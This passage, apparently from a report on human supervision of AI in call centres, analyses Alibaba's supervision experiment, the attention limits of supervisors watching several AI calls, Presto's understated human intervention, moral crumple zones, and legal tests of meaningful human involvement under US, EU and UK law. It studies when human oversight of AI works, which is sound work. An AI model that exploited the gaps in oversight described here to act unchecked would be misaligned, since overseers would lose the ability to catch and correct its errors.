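In a stricter arrangement, a person approves the AI's replies before the customer sees them. Enterprise AI World's *ASAPP's Update to GenerativeAgent Increases Transparency, Trust, and Control at Scale* describes one such product, intended partly for companies that do not yet trust the AI to work alone. Approval gives the person a chance to stop each reply, but not necessarily much time to consider it. Taobao chats average about 7.7 minutes and 7.2 exchanges, or roughly one exchange every 64 seconds. Someone approving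 every reply in four such chats at once would have about 16 seconds for each, including the time to remember which customer it was for.

### Alibaba's supervision experiment

Alibaba tested its system from August 15 to 31, 2024. It randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI in some chats while handling the rest themselves, and 345 to handle every chat without it. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, used the difference-in-differences method described earlier to analyze 680,676 chats from August, including the two weeks before the test.

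The AI could handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. Workers who supervised the AI therefore still spent most of the day answering customers themselves.

| Type of chat | Length | Average rating, out of 5 | Customers returning with the same problem within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the AI could take | 16.8% shorter | 0.412 lower | No significant change |
| Chats left to people | 1.8% shorter | 0.091 higher | No significant change |
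| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |

In chats the AI could take, customers got faster service but liked it less. They do not seem to have been much more likely to come back with the same problem, but this result is less certain because Wang and colleagues found a significant increase of 2.5 percentage points when they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day.

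The improvement in the other chats is more surprising, because the AI had no part in them. Workers who supervised the AI had as many chats open as before, but they switched away from the ones they were handling themselves slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each. Wang and colleagues think the AI's chats needed less of the workers' attention, which left more for the other customers. This benefit could be hard to keep if the company wanted workers to watch the AI more closely, because they would have less attention left for their own chats.

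Average ratings held up partly because the AI handled so few chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the loss in the AI's chats would outweigh the gain in the others once the AI took more than about 18% of them:

0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.412) = 0.18

The effects would probably change as the AI took on more work, and the 2024 system is now old. But the overall result does not show that Alibaba could have given the AI half its chats without lowering ratings.

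### How the supervised chats ended

Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of the supervised chats into four groups by who or what started the takeover. They matched each chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches.

| What happened | Chats | Length | Average rating | Customers returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
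| Technical alert, because the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 (44.1%) | 19.1% longer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Emotional alert, because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful | 954 (8.6%) | 40.8% longer | 0.928 lower | 6 points more |
| Takeover started by the worker | 1,362 (12.3%) | 9.5% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points fewer, marginally significant |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | 64.6% shorter | 0.858 lower | No significant difference |

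Because the lengths are logarithmic approximations, chats with no takeover were really about 48% shorter, and those with an emotional alert about 50% longer.

People took over 7,195 of these chats (65%), so the AI finished only about a third alone. Workers started 19% of the takeovers (1,362), and the software started the rest. Some alerts may have come before workers had time to act, so the software's larger share doesn't show that workers overlooked those problems. The 5,236 chats with no alert are better evidence of whether workers were watching. They took over 26% of these, which suggests they weren't just letting the AI proceed unchecked.

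When workers took over chats after technical alerts, the chats took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had handled everything. Customers may not mind much when a problem is too complicated for the AI, as long as someone competent takes over promptly.

Most of the fall in ratings came from chats in which no worker took over. Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating gives a total fall of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 found in the main analysis. Chats with no takeover account for 0.30 points, about two-thirds of the total, while those with emotional alerts account for 0.08. This calculation is rough because only about 17% of customers left a rating, but it suggests that stepping in sooner when customers are angry would prevent only a small part of the fall.

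Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in these chats to the AI's communication style, because customers were no more likely to return with the same problem than if a person had served them. If so, there was often no particular mistake for a supervisor to catch. But repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of mistakes, because a customer who believes a wrong refusal has no reason to ask again.

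### Why takeovers failed with frustrated customers

The emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat. Technical alerts and takeovers started by workers came much earlier, when customers were still moderately annoyed. Estimating roughly from the averages, the AI and the customer had exchanged messages about seven times before an emotional alert and about three times before a technical one.

Workers also seemed to try less hard after an emotional alert. Wang and colleagues had a language model assess what workers wrote after taking over, and two research assistants checked 500 of its assessments.

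| After the takeover | Worker-started | Technical alert | Emotional alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 9.9 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 60% | 65% | 43% |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 57% | 58% | 44% |
| Quality of solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.71 |

After emotional alerts, workers asked fewer useful questions and offered vaguer solutions, but they were about as empathetic as usual. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the customer was already lost. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after learning that their efforts make no difference.

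Some of these differences are small, and the worker's lower share of the total is partly an effect of timing. If the AI has already handled seven exchanges, that share will be lower even if the worker does just as much. The drop in initiative is harder to explain by timing, though the worker may have fewer questions to ask if the customer has already given the AI all the details.

Pay may also matter. Taobao's gig workers are paid per chat. Alibaba adjusted the rate for quality in chats left to people, but for chats the AI could take, it paid only by the number of chats, whether the AI or the worker finished them. A worker who took over did more work for the same money, so they had no obvious financial reason to spend an extra five minutes winning back an angry customer. This may have made it easier to give up on difficult chats, but it cannot explain why effort fell only after emotional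 alerts, since the same rule applied to all the AI's chats. The 1,362 takeovers that workers started without an alert are more impressive given that they earned nothing extra for them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early takeovers work better. That is plausible, but the experiment randomly assigned which workers had the AI, not when they took over. Each chat belonged to one of the four groups based on what happened during it.

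Matching on a dozen characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past results, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was, removed some of the resulting bias. It could not account for a short temper that showed only later. Suppose two customers begin with the same calm question, but one is easily annoyed. If she gets the AI, she may trigger an emotional alert, while her match in the other group may never lose his temper. Part of the 0.928-point difference would then come from the customers' temperaments. For chats with no takeover, the bias should go in the opposite direction, because the software had detected no serious frustration, so it is unlikely to explain their low ratings.

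The samples were also small, with 446 rated chats for the emotional-alert estimate and 418 for the estimate of worker-started takeovers, including the matches. If the two estimates are independent, their 0.40-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. A firmer test would randomly delay or hide some alerts, as the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial did, and compare what happened to similar customers.

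If the software alerts workers earlier, at milder signs of frustration, it will also interrupt them for customers who would have been fine. Another option is to have some workers only supervise. Wang and colleagues think these specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they could gradually lose their knowledge of the ordinary job. They would also spend their days with customers whom the AI had already frustrated.

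### How much attention each call gets

Supervision saves a company money mainly if one person can watch several conversations. On October 8, the speech AI company Sanas (2026) announced Supervised AI, promising a human "at the helm" of every AI conversation. One supervisor can oversee up to four live calls, with alerts that indicate when to intervene, according to *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026). The supervisor can listen in, privately guide the AI, take over the call and later hand it back.

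A supervisor who divides their time equally among four calls can listen to each for 15 seconds a minute. If the AI states the wrong delivery date in one short sentence, the supervisor has about a one in four chance of hearing it. A live transcript would help the supervisor catch up, but it could contain the same wrong date.

Takeovers reduce this time further. Let *n* be the number of calls and *u* the share of each call that the supervisor has to handle personally. The share of time left for watching each call is:

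(1 − *nu*) ÷ *n*

If a supervisor of four calls has to handle 10% of each one, takeovers use 40% of their time. The remaining 60% leaves 15% for each call, or nine seconds a minute. The table also gives the chance that at least one of the other three calls needs the supervisor while they are handling the fourth, assuming problems arise independently.

| Share of each call the supervisor has to handle | Watching time per minute of each call | Chance that another call also needs the supervisor |
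|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 seconds | None |
| 10% | 9 seconds | 27% |
| 20% | 3 seconds | 49% |
| 25% | None | 58% |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time the supervisor needs to switch between calls and work out what has happened. At 25%, the supervisor is fully occupied with takeovers and can no longer watch for mistakes that do not trigger an alert.

Exotel's claims are much more ambitious. Sharma writes that one person can effectively oversee "dozens" of AI conversations, but gives no data for this. A supervisor with 24 calls would have 2.5 seconds a minute for each, even without taking any over. If calls did need a person, each could get help for at most 4.2% of its length on average, or about ten seconds of a four-minute call. At that ratio, the supervisor would mostly wait for alerts, and the company would rely on the alert software to notice errors.

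Alibaba's experiment provides some independent evidence of how much help an AI needs. Across all four groups combined, people handled about 40% of the exchanges in the supervised chats. If people had to handle the same share of four phone calls at once, the calls would require 1.6 supervisors. Workers can type in several chats at once but cannot talk on several calls, and a newer AI should need less help. Still, a company considering one supervisor for every four calls should first measure how much of each call its own supervisors have to handle.

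The experiment is less useful as a test of the ratio of AI chats to supervisors. Workers had an average of 3.14 chats open, a number similar to Sanas's limit, but the AI could take so few chats that a worker would rarely have been supervising more than one at a time. Alibaba did not test what happens when the AI handles all of a worker's open chats, or compare workers supervising two, four and eight AI chats.

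More general research gives reason for caution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that watching an AI in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but often demands more than they can manage. People may not realize they are falling behind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw an AI that wrote code were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

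### When companies hide or discourage takeovers

A company that wants to sell its AI has a reason to understate how often people step in. Presto sold a voice AI that took orders at drive-through restaurants and claimed that it eliminated the need for human order taking. The SEC, the American financial markets regulator, found that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of the orders. Presto also reported a high rate of orders "without human intervention", but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff.

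People may step in when they do not need to, so a high takeover rate does not necessarily mean that the AI was failing. About 70% of Presto's orders later required human intervention, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. Presto's chief executive, Lefevre, argued that workers stepped in too often, which made the AI look less efficient and prevented it from learning from unusual orders. The company planned to let the AI work alone in some restaurants and warned them that the AI would probably do worse at first.

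Lefevre may have been right about some of the takeovers. But when the AI is left to learn from its mistakes, customers have to live with them, which may be acceptable for a burger order but not for a blocked bank account. If managers treat each takeover as a failure of the AI, or of the worker who distrusted it, workers will also learn to wait before stepping in. At Alibaba, results were worst when workers waited a long time.

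### Whether supervisors become a "moral crumple zone"

When an automated system fails, the person overseeing it can take the blame despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person closest to the technology protects the technology's reputation.

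One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. They had to understand the problem amid confusing alarms, and one of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the sensors, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes.

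Elish calls the sudden return of control the "handoff problem". With automation, people get less practice and tend to become less attentive, but they must still perform well in an emergency. Taking over a call is far less dangerous, but the worker is in a similar position. The AI handles the easy part of the conversation and hands over the rest, often after the customer has lost patience.

The metaphor fits only if the worker also gets the blame, which is doubtful at Alibaba. Workers were responsible for completing the AI's chats, and the late alerts limited what they could do. But Wang and colleagues describe the quality multiplier only for chats assigned to people, so a poor rating on an AI chat does not seem to have reduced the worker's pay. Workers absorbed customers' anger, but that is not the same as being held responsible for the AI's failure.

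Supervisors could become a crumple zone if a company based their bonuses on the ratings of every conversation they oversee. When the AI handled an entire Alibaba chat without the worker taking over, ratings were 0.858 points lower than in similar chats with a person. Under such a pay rule, supervisors would lose money because customers disliked the AI, and the company's records would attribute the poor ratings to them.

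Presto's order takers were in almost the opposite position, because they did much of the work and the company credited the AI. Both arrangements can exist at the same company if it credits the AI for smooth conversations and blames bad ones on poor supervision.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicized accidents, when reporters blame someone before investigators have finished. Mistakes about refunds rarely make the news, so a call center manager's first impression is more likely to come from the activity log. Sanas's product logs everything the supervisor and the AI do. The log of a failed call might show that an alert appeared at 10:02 and the supervisor took over at 10:04. The two-minute delay looks careless unless the manager also checks the other three calls and finds that the supervisor was busy with one of them.

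Elish also gives an example in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A supervisor who never gets an alert about the kettle customer is in much the same position as those technicians, but nobody will spend months investigating a £30 refund. The supervisor's best protection is a log that covers all four calls and records which one they were listening to.

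## What courts and regulators accept as a real human decision

A log like that can also become legal evidence. Several laws treat a decision differently if a person made it, so a company may add people to an automated operation partly for legal reasons. A judge or regulator then has to decide whether those people are involved enough for the decision to count as human. American courts once accepted a single mouse click as enough, while American regulators rejected an arrangement in which a person chose every reply.

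### Workers who clicked to place calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 US law, restricts calls to cell phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Before 2021, courts generally asked whether a system could dial numbers without human intervention. LiveVox, a call-center software supplier, sold a system that required minimal human intervention on every call.

In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program*, federal judge Bumb (2018) described a calling system in which software showed cell phone numbers to a worker called a clicker, who clicked a box to dial each one. If somebody answered, the clicker transferred the call to a second worker, who spoke with them. In about nine months of 2015, a student loan agency used the system to call Maurice Collins 206 times about late payments, although he had asked the agency at least once to stop.

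According to Collins, clickers worked through a list of numbers and had no button to skip or decline one. He argued that human intervention had to be "meaningful" to count. Judge Bumb acknowledged that the clicker's role "may seem minimal" but ruled for the agency because the system could not place a call until someone clicked.

Other courts agreed. By then, at least nine rulings had found that the system was not an automatic dialer and none had found that it was, according to the law firm Sessions' tally, *LiveVox HCI Is Still Not an Autodialer So Stop Asking*. One of the courts had to apply a broader definition that included systems a person merely turns on. It still ruled that the system was not an automatic dialer, because the clickers had to act on each call instead of starting the system once, as National Law Review's *LiveVox HCI Not an ATDS Under Marks v. Crunch* reports.

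A clicker could therefore decide when to place a call, or hold up the list by refusing to click, but could not take Collins off the list. The loan agency had a separate system for landlines that did not need a click for each call. LiveVox's own help page, *Human Call Initiator (HCI) Clicker Agents* (Parkhill), says the service can reduce the risk of breaking the 1991 law and is faster than dialing by hand.

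In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court largely removed the need for call centers to have workers click to start each call. It ruled that a system counts as an automatic dialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. Most call centers dial from customer lists, so few modern systems meet this definition, whether or not anyone clicks, although some states have broader rules. The justices also rejected an interpretation that would have required courts to decide how much automation is too much.

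### Operators who played recorded clips

Soundboard operators had more to do. They listened to the customer and responded with recorded clips. If no clip fit, they could speak to the customer directly, according to Olshan's *FTC's Opinion on Soundboards Upheld by Court*.

The Federal Trade Commission restricts prerecorded telemarketing calls. In 2009 its staff advised that soundboard calls were exempt, because the two sides could have a conversation. By 2016 the agency had received many complaints from people who could not get appropriate answers, even when they asked for a live person. It had also learned that operators were often handling several calls at once.

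In November 2016, the staff reversed their advice. They wrote that companies were widely using soundboards in a way that did not amount to a "normal, continuous, two-way conversation" with a live person, according to the 2017 court opinion in *Soundboard Association v. FTC*. The association, which represented companies that made and used the technology, sued to block the change and lost. An appeals court dismissed the case on April 27, 2018, as reported in Orrick's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC’s 2016 staff letter on soundboard technology* (2018). The court held that a staff letter was not the agency's final action, so it did not decide whether the staff had interpreted the rule correctly.

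A worker who handles three chats at once and sends suggested replies with one click has a job similar to a soundboard operator's. The robocall rule does not apply to that worker, because it covers recorded messages in telemarketing calls. But FTC staff considered how many conversations each operator had to handle and whether customers got sensible answers, as well as what the operator could do in theory, and that evidence would be just as relevant to a co-pilot.

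### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Uber used software to flag suspected fraud by drivers, and permanently deactivated some of their accounts. Several drivers sued, arguing that a machine had dismissed them. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber replied that two members of its risk team in Krakow, Poland, had reviewed the cases under internal protocols.

A lower court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that people had made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, says the court found that Uber had not shown the team's review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The summary also mentions cases in which the risk team talked to the driver before making the final decision. A conversation can give the reviewer evidence that the software did not have, such as an innocent reason for an unusual route.

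The court also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets allowed it to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not immediately give the drivers that information, and in October 2023 another Amsterdam ruling confirmed that it had failed to comply. Uber was ordered to pay €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an announcement by the drivers' union, ADCU.

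| | LiveVox clickers | Soundboard operators | Uber's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person could decide | When to place each call | Which clip to play, or whether to speak | Formally, whether to deactivate the driver |
| Test | Could the system dial without a person? | Was this a normal conversation with a live person? | Was the review more than a token act? |
| Result | Not an automatic dialer | Robocalls | Automated decisions |

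The laws have different purposes, which explains some of the disagreement, but the LiveVox courts also set a much easier test than the Amsterdam court. They looked for a step that required a person, and any compulsory click satisfies that. The Amsterdam court wanted evidence that the person had affected the decision. If a chat worker has to click "send" before each AI reply goes out, every reply passes the LiveVox test, even if the worker reads none of them.

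### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The outcome of the Uber case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in those two cases the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

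European data protection authorities advise that for a decision to fall outside Article 22, the person reviewing it needs the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who confirms a failed call without listening to it would have trouble meeting that standard.

The European Court of Justice broadened the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold this score to banks. One bank refused a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

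The same reasoning could apply to automated call scoring. If a manager signs every bonus statement but relies heavily on the software's scores, a court could find that the software made the decision. This is an inference, because SCHUFA was separate from the bank that used its score, whereas an employer usually runs its own scoring. A worker would also have to show that the decision had a significant effect. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and losing 40% of variable pay might. A customer wrongly denied a £30 refund would have a much weaker claim, even if no person looked at the case.

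Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behavior. The government can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

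The act gives companies more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, companies must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an employer doesn't have to provide them if it can show meaningful human involvement in, for example, a bonus decision. This gives employers a reason to exaggerate their managers' role in the decision.

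Pannini and Benassi want stricter legal requirements for meaningful oversight and point out that Britain has no law specifically about AI. The EU has one, but its oversight rules cover only some call center software.

### Which call-center software is high-risk

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what the supplier intends the software to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list of high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

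In the Commission's view, involving a person does not make a system less risky, because the system's purpose stays the same. A supplier can claim an exemption if the software performs only a narrow task, such as sorting documents, but not simply because a person must approve the output.

#### Worker scoring

Software that monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behavior is high-risk, whether or not it affects their pay. The European Commission counts measures of speed and quality as performance, and following workplace rules and responsiveness to clients as behavior. Automated call scoring fits this description closely. Suppliers will also find it hard to claim an exemption, because software that profiles people cannot be exempt, and the Commission gives evaluating someone's performance at work as an example of profiling.

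Software that an employer uses only to meet an external legal obligation, and not to evaluate staff, falls outside this category. The exclusion is narrow. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, used its call reviews both to meet its regulator's requirements and to analyse performance. The act does not govern its use of the software on British staff, but an EU firm doing the same could not rely on the exclusion.

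The Commission also excludes tools that help workers without pressing them to be more productive, as long as any warnings go only to the worker. A co-pilot that warns a worker about a missing identity check could therefore be excluded, but not if it also sends the warning to a supervisor.

#### Ordinary customer suggestions

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include refunds for kettles, so a co-pilot that only advises on them is not high-risk, and the Act's high-risk rules do not require the worker to oversee it. A company that calls that worker the human check is usually describing its own policy.

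The European Commission gives the example of an app that recommends busy areas to food couriers. The app is not high-risk because couriers can ignore the recommendations without penalty, the company keeps no specific register of who accepted or rejected them, and refusing does not reduce a courier's access to future work. Many co-pilots would fail to meet at least one of these conditions. If a company records each worker's adherence and includes it in a performance score, the co-pilot has become part of a system for evaluating workers, even if its advice is only about refunds. The Commission would assess the co-pilot and the scoring program together if their combined output materially influenced a decision about an individual.

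The subject of the call matters too. The Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a public benefits case handler's legal questions about whether a particular person is eligible, even though the case handler makes the final decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt. Banking software used only for customer service falls outside the high-risk category for credit scoring, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

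#### Emergency-call triage

Software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls is high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples is software almost identical to the Copenhagen system. It checks calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker, who still makes the decision. Software that only transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not classify the emergency.

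This distinction may understate the risk of transcription errors. A wrong word can mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong classification, and the call-taker may have less reason to question the word.

| Use | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Scoring or monitoring workers | High-risk |
| Refund suggestions that the worker can freely ignore | Not high-risk |
| Refund suggestions whose rejection lowers a worker's score | High-risk as part of worker evaluation |
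| Advice on a person's eligibility for essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Classifying emergency calls | High-risk |
| Transcribing emergency calls without classifying them | Not high-risk |
| Detecting customers' emotions from their voices | High-risk |

The last row affects companies whose AI talks to customers. The high-risk examples include software that listens for anger in a customer's voice to decide when to transfer the call to a person, and this software would need human oversight under the rule. Software that does the same job by looking for frustrated wording in a chat, as Alibaba's did, would not fall into this category because it analyzes text instead of the voice.

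### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

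For call scoring, the overseer will usually be a manager, who would need enough training to recognize that a bad transcript can lower a score and enough authority to restore the points. The worker on the call is in no position to oversee the system because it is evaluating them.

These requirements were due to apply to worker scoring and emergency triage from August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, as the National Law Review reports. They will now apply to these systems from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

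Even after that, some systems may remain outside the rules because the act has a grace period. It generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. A call center that buys scoring software in 2027 could benefit from this for years, although the GDPR already applies to the data it collects.

### The ban on reading workers' emotions

One AI Act ban already applies directly to call centers. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes that since February 2, 2025, the EU has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons.

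The Commission published guidelines on these bans two days later. They are not binding, and the European Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). In one of the guidelines' examples, a call center may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions (CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*).

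Customers and workers speak on the same call, so software that detects emotions might pick up both. In that case, the guidelines call for safeguards and for making sure that the software does not track employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A call center could do this by analyzing only the customer's side of the recording, and it should check that the worker's voice does not leak into it.

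Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban applies to employers as well as suppliers and covers virtual workplaces. People who work from home therefore have the same protection as those in the office.

The law firm Wiggin describes a narrow exception to the call-center example for systems used only for training, provided the results do not reach human resources or affect the worker's assessment or promotion. A private practice tool that tells a new worker they sound impatient could qualify, but not if it also sends that result to a supervisor for an appraisal.

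Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. A program that reads a transcript and marks a worker down for saying "unfair" therefore appears to be outside the ban, even though the text began as speech. It would probably still be high-risk, because it scores a worker. Whether software judges tone, as the British union representatives suspected, would matter most in the EU, but British workers do not have this ban.

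Volume is another borderline case. Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. Prompting a worker to speak more quietly may be lawful, but labeling the same worker as angry would not be. Many co-pilots recognize emotions only as a secondary function, and the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers such systems, for example transcription software that can also infer emotions.

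Regulators had started to restrict emotion-analysis software before the ban. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority, relying on the GDPR, ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in voice recordings. The authority paid particular attention to employees' vulnerability as subordinates.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions, required officials to have discretion over the software's advice, or demanded that human involvement be meaningful.

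Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, because they often defer to bad advice, override good advice or bring in their own biases. Yet the policies still make it easier to adopt faulty software. An agency can answer criticism of the software by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person can then take the blame for its errors. Oversight gives everyone a false sense of security without requiring anyone to show that the software should be used at all.

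Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

LiveVox is a good commercial example of the second step. The click made the system easier to defend in court, but Collins kept getting calls. Uber fared worse in its case because the court examined the review itself, not just whether it had happened.

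The 2026 draft guidelines address part of Green's objection. A company cannot move software out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer, and human oversight is only one requirement for software in that category, alongside others such as accuracy. In one example, the European Commission treats a ride-hailing company's system for setting drivers' pay as high-risk even though it has formal human oversight, with appeals that rarely change the outcome. But Article 22 of the GDPR and the new British rules still create the incentive that worries Green, since a decision with enough human involvement falls outside their safeguards.

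Another reply is that people sometimes catch errors, and recent evidence supports both this and Green's doubts. In the 2025 study by Sexton and colleagues, NHS 111 clinicians removed false alarms but missed urgent cases. In Alibaba's supervision experiment, published in 2026, workers stepped into some chats unprompted but stayed out of others that customers rated poorly. Under a rule that only required a person to be present, all these results would count as equally good oversight.

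Pannini and Benassi want people involved for a more practical reason, since workers seemed to resent AI scores less where a manager could correct them. Green could reply that this is the danger, because a review that makes people feel better may also make them more willing to accept a faulty score. The two views are compatible if the company has to show how often managers correct scores and whether the corrections are right.

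Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often cannot avoid. A customer who distrusts a shop's refund process can go elsewhere, so the case for public approval of the shop's co-pilot is weak. Call-center workers have less choice about the software that scores them, so it seems reasonable to require evidence before that software is launched. Worker representatives could review it in place of the public, to whom Green assigns that role.

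### How the legal tests compare with the four conditions

None of the legal tests covers all four conditions of real oversight. The table shows how far each one considers them.

| Legal test | Can notice an error | Has time to act | Has authority to choose otherwise | Is not penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveVox rulings | No | No | No, a required click was enough | No |
| FTC staff's 2016 letter | Partly, through complaints about poor answers | Partly, through operators' handling of several calls | No | No |
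| GDPR Article 22 and its guidance | Yes, through competence and relevant data | Not directly | Yes | No |
| British "meaningful human involvement" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Not directly, though overseers must have support | Yes | No |

Courts and regulators most readily accept a reviewer's authority and knowledge as evidence of a real human decision, probably because a regulator can check both on paper. A company can produce a job description that gives managers the power to change scores, and their training certificates. It is harder to document that managers had enough time, but a court could still find that a review was not meaningful because they lacked it.

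The largest gap concerns penalties for correcting the software. Suppose a manager can correct any score but has to explain each correction to a senior manager, and too many corrections lower the manager's own bonus. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 doesn't clearly forbid this. A judge might decide that it undermines the manager's authority, but would have to know about the bonus first. The courier example in the draft guidelines uses penalties to determine whether software is high-risk, not whether oversight works.

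### The records behind an oversight claim

Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers had done enough. A call center that claims its workers or managers are a real check on the AI should expect to have to prove it too, and a record that somebody clicked "approve" will not be sufficient. The company needs evidence of which errors people had a chance to catch, how much time they had, and what happened to them when they disagreed with the AI.

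| Claim | Records that would support it | Records that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People catch errors | A sample of suggestions or scores checked against independent evidence, with the number of errors caught and missed | High approval rates with no check of accuracy |
| They have time | The time between the AI's output and the person's response, the workload at that moment and the time a proper check takes | Responses much faster than any possible check |
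| They can override | Each override, the reason for it and whether it changed the outcome | Overrides that a supervisor or the system routinely reverses |
| Overriding is safe | Later scores, bonuses, schedules and discipline for people who overrode | Lower scores after correct overrides |

The sample has to use evidence from outside the system, such as the courier's record for the kettle call. It also has to include outputs that people accepted, because a file of only overrides contains none of the errors they missed.

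The AI's real errors may be too rare to test whether workers catch them. A company can instead replay old calls in training and add errors to some of the AI's suggestions, so that no customer is harmed. Even if workers catch all of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate could be about 3%. They may also be more alert in a test than on a busy afternoon, so the company should use normal time limits and check a sample of real calls as well.

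Time records can disprove a claim that workers checked the AI's suggestions before responding. If it takes a minute to find the courier's record, but half of all workers' responses come within four seconds of the suggestion, then at least half of the responses were made without checking the record. A long interval proves less, because the worker may have been listening to the customer or dealing with another chat.

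To check whether workers are penalized for overriding the AI, the company should compare workers who correctly overrode it with those who correctly followed it on similar calls. If the first group averages 82 points in automated scoring and the second averages 90, workers are losing eight points for catching errors. The company should also compare handle time, bonuses and coaching, since a penalty may not appear in the score.

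The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short. A worker who challenges an annual bonus could need a log from 11 months earlier. The logs may also leave out the most important facts, such as whether a delivery date was available anywhere except the transcript.

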